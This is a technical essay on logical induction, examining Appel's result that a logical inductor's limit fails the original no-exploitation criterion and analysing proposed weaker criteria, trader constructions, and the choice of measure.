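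### What the Occam condition is for

We could drop the Occam condition entirely. Every coherent list of fixed prices would then pass, but we would lose a lot.

Suppose a market's price for an undecidable sentence φ falls toward zero. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a buy-and-hold trader who buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, getting infinitely many shares for at most a dollar. A logical inductor's limiting price for an undecidable sentence is therefore above zero, although its price on particular days can be zero.

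Simpler sentences have a higher guaranteed minimum for their limiting price, which explains the reference to Occam's razor. By the paper's Occam Bounds theorem, there is a constant C > 0 such that every sentence φ that the theory doesn't refute has a limiting price of at least C·2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Every ten bits added to that length lower the guaranteed minimum by a factor of 1,024.

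Coherence alone does not guarantee this. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner's language might contain the symbol for set membership while its theory has no axioms about it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if such a reasoner treated the ZFC axioms as independent coin flips, it would give probability zero to all of them being true together. A no-arbitrage condition would not rule out these probabilities.

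### Gains that have to last

One of Appel's proposals is that a trader's value must tend to infinity, not just reach higher and higher peaks. This excludes Appel's own trader, which is down a dollar on most days and up only briefly.

In a comment on Appel's post, Eisenstat sketched a different trader that seems to defeat every constant distribution even under this rule. It buys and never sells shares in a chain of sentences φ₁, "φ₁ and φ₂", "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃" and so on, spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the n-th. It chooses the φ's so that a share of the n-th conjunction costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so it gets at least one share of each and spends at most a dollar in all. In a world where all the φ's are true, every share is worth a dollar.

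The trader finds suitable sentences by trial and error. If a conjunction turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells it, along with every longer conjunction that contains it, and tries another sentence. The trader gets its money back because prices are fixed.

Eisenstat thought turning this into a proof would be routine, but the sketch leaves two problems open. A trader's orders must be continuous in the prices, so it can't simply switch sentences when a price crosses a threshold. It also has to write its orders in polynomial time. We can solve both problems with the sentence tree.

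On day n, let the trader consider all strings of at most log₂ n bits, of which there are fewer than 2n. It starts with a weight of 1 at the top of the tree and divides the weight at each branching. If σ0 and σ1 are the two continuations of a string σ, the fraction of σ's weight that goes to σ0 is

sₙ(σ) = min(1, max(0, 1 − n·(Pₙ(σ0) − Pₙ(σ1)))),

and the rest goes to σ1. If σ0 costs no more than σ1, it gets all the weight. If σ0 costs a tenth of a cent more, the weight moves gradually to σ1 and is all there from day 1,000 on. The rule is continuous every day, but it gets sharper as n grows, and for fixed prices each choice is eventually all or nothing.

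Let wₙ(σ) be the weight that reaches σ. Each day the trader sells its old holdings and buys

wₙ(σ)/max(1, 2ᵐ·Pₙ(σ)) shares of each string σ of m bits.

These shares cost at most wₙ(σ)·2⁻ᵐ dollars. The weights at each level add up to 1, so level m costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars and all the levels together cost less than a dollar. With fixed prices, the trader can never lose more than that.

One path always follows the cheaper continuation, choosing 0 in a tie. The price of its first m bits is at most 2⁻ᵐ. From some day on, all the weight at the first m levels is on this path, so the trader holds exactly one share of each of the first m strings along it. In a world whose bits follow the path, the trader is up at least m − 1 dollars on every later day. This holds for every m, so the trader's gains tend to infinity. Over any theory with a full sentence tree, every coherent constant distribution is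 therefore still exploitable when gains are required to last.

In the coin market every choice is a tie, so the path is all zeros. On day 1,024 the trader holds ten shares that cost it just under a dollar. If every flip is tails, the trader is up just over nine dollars and will never fall below nine. But if the fourth flip is heads, only its first three shares can pay, and its value stays near two dollars at best. The trader's value tends to infinity only if every flip is tails, which has probability zero.

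### Gains in more than a few worlds

Appel's other proposal deals with worlds like this by counting a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur on a set of worlds with positive measure, "according to some appropriate measure". Under the fair-coin measure, this excludes the trader we just built. But it doesn't exclude Appel's original trader, whose value has ever-higher peaks in every world of the coin market, so the proposal doesn't save the fair-coin prices.

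It doesn't save P∞ either, although the argument is harder. Suppose again that the bits are new symbols that no axiom mentions. Appel's trader then has limited winnings against P∞ only in worlds whose whole string of bits has positive probability. At most 100 strings can have a probability of 1% or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on, so we can list all the strings with positive probability. If their probabilities added up to 1, the trader's winnings would be unlimited only in a set of worlds with probability zero.

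A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that they add up to less than 1. It uses the universal semimeasure M from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, prints an output that begins with σ. By the theorem, there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(σ) > C·M(σ) for every finite string σ.

One program the computer might receive makes it copy the rest of its random input to the output. This program has a fixed positive probability, and its output is a string of fair coin flips. So there is a constant c > 0 such that P∞(σ) is at least c·2⁻ᵐ for every string σ of m bits. P∞ therefore gives any set of infinite strings at least c times its fair-coin probability.

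Under the fair-coin measure, any list of individual strings has probability 0, so the set of all other strings has probability 1. P∞ must then give that set a probability of at least c. Appel's trader wins an unlimited amount on each string in the set, so P∞ fails whether we use P∞ or the fair-coin measure.

### The two proposals together

Under both proposals together, a trader exploits a market only if its losses are bounded and its value tends to infinity on a set of worlds with positive measure. No trader can then exploit a coherent constant distribution V if we use V itself as the measure.

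Suppose a trader can never be down more than a dollar. At V's prices every trade is worth zero on average, so the trader's total holdings are too. The probability that it is up at least 99 dollars on a given day is then at most 1%, since a higher probability would make the average positive. More generally, the probability that it is up at least K dollars is at most 1/(K + 1).

Now suppose that the trader's value tends to infinity with probability p. For any K, the probability that it is up at least K dollars must eventually come as close to p as we like, or exceed it. So p is at most 1/(K + 1) for every K, which means that p is zero. The same argument works for any other limit on the trader's losses. (It is a simple case of Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of averages.)

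The combination works because the two traders fail in different ways. Against fair coins, Appel's trader reaches its peaks in every world but can't stay at them. The other trader keeps its gains, but it makes them in only one world.

However, this test is much too easy to pass. Suppose V assigns probability one to every flip being heads, with no justification. A trader can take a free share of "the first flip is tails" every day, and the value of its holdings tends to infinity in every world where the first flip is tails. These gains don't count, because V gives all those worlds probability zero. A distribution judged by its own probabilities can therefore be arbitrarily dogmatic, so the Occam condition no longer constrains fixed prices.

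### Choosing the measure

We can avoid this by using the same measure for every market. If that measure is fair coin flips, the distribution that gives heads probability 1 fails, since the first flip is tails in half the worlds. P∞ still passes, because any set of worlds that has probability zero under P∞ also has probability zero under fair coin flips. But the fair-coin prices also pass, even though they give probability zero to every pattern the flips might follow.

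A better choice is Q, the limit of some particular logical inductor. Like every inductor's limit, Q gives positive probability to any infinite string of bits that a program can print. If a program computes a coherent list of fixed rational prices, the path of cheaper continuations is such a string, and the trader we built from Eisenstat's idea makes lasting, unlimited gains along it. So every computable constant distribution fails over a theory that leaves the bits open, while Q passes.

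It is less clear how the limits of other logical inductors fare when measured by Q. *Universal Inductors*, a post written soon after the logical induction paper, asks whether the limits of any two inductors over the same theory must dominate each other, meaning that each gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. If so, the two limits agree about which sets of worlds have probability zero, and it doesn't matter which inductor supplies the measure. Otherwise, a limit that passes by its own measure might fail by another's.

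The original criterion avoids this question because it doesn't use a measure. It counts a gain in any plausible world, so we don't have to decide in advance which worlds are worth taking seriously. Weakening it in this way requires putting a prior distribution into the definition of good reasoning. That is a drawback, though I don't think it is fatal to the proposal.

### Methods that must work for every theory

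The criterion, weakened or not, tests a market against one deductive process at a time, so a market can pass by using answers known in advance. For example, the list of truth values that passed the original criterion when the deductive process was fast contained all the answers before the first day.

A stricter standard applies to methods, which turn the deductive process's output so far into prices and must pass for every deductive process. The obvious way to turn the fair-coin prices into a method is to condition them on each day's output. Suppose the process announces one flip a day and every flip is heads. The method still prices heads on tomorrow's flip at 50 cents, however long the run of heads. A trader who buys one share of it each day makes 50 cents a day in every world that remains plausible. The method fails the original criterion and both of Appel's weaker versions, separately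 or combined.

This suggests that weakening the criterion may make little difference to methods that have to work for every deductive process. Since 2021, researchers have described an unpublished theorem to this effect. It concerns a weaker criterion that some constant distributions meet. According to the theorem, any method that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. As of 2024, the proof had not appeared, and informal accounts differ on whether the theorem covers methods that no program can compute.

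It can't cover Appel's two proposals combined. Let P∞ be the limit of a logical inductor over a theory with no axioms, and consider the method that conditions P∞ on each day's deductive output. Uniform Non-Dogmatism ensures that everything a consistent process will ever output has positive joint probability, so the conditioning is always well defined. The measure for each process is P∞ conditioned on all of its output.

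The earlier argument about averages still works if, when the process rules out a world, we freeze the trader's value there at its level when the world was last plausible. Each day's trade is worth zero on average over the remaining worlds, so the average over all worlds, including the frozen ones, stays at zero. No value falls below the trader's limit on losses. The trader's value can therefore tend to infinity only with probability zero, and the method passes for every consistent deductive process. But when the process outputs only tautologies, the method posts P∞ every day, which fails the original criterion.

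So the theorem can be true for this combination only if it is restricted to computable methods. That would still be enough for most purposes, since the original definition of a market requires computable prices.

### How much the result should worry us

In August 2018 a reader of *History of the Development of Logical Induction* asked Garrabrant whether the criterion should be modified because of Appel's result. Some people who work on logical induction find the result odd but not very damaging, while others regard it as a serious barrier. By 2026 at least one reader had given up on logical induction because of it.

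We expect a reasoner who keeps learning to approach a state of maximal knowledge that is at least as good as any earlier state. Critics therefore worry that a criterion rejecting this final state may measure something other than good reasoning.

Part of the answer is that the criterion captures improvement in another way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. But the theorem covers only beliefs on later days, and P∞ does not belong to any day. It doesn't explain why someone who could adopt P∞ from the start should be worse off by the criterion's standard.

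The weaker versions give a better answer. Appel's trader doesn't reveal a mistake in P∞, because by P∞'s own probabilities no trader with limited losses has any chance of lasting, unlimited gains, so I think Appel is right that the original criterion is too strong. But this is a poor reason to abandon logical induction. Both proposals only reduce the set of traders that count as exploiting a market, so every logical inductor meets the weaker versions, and everything Garrabrant and colleagues proved about inductors remains true.
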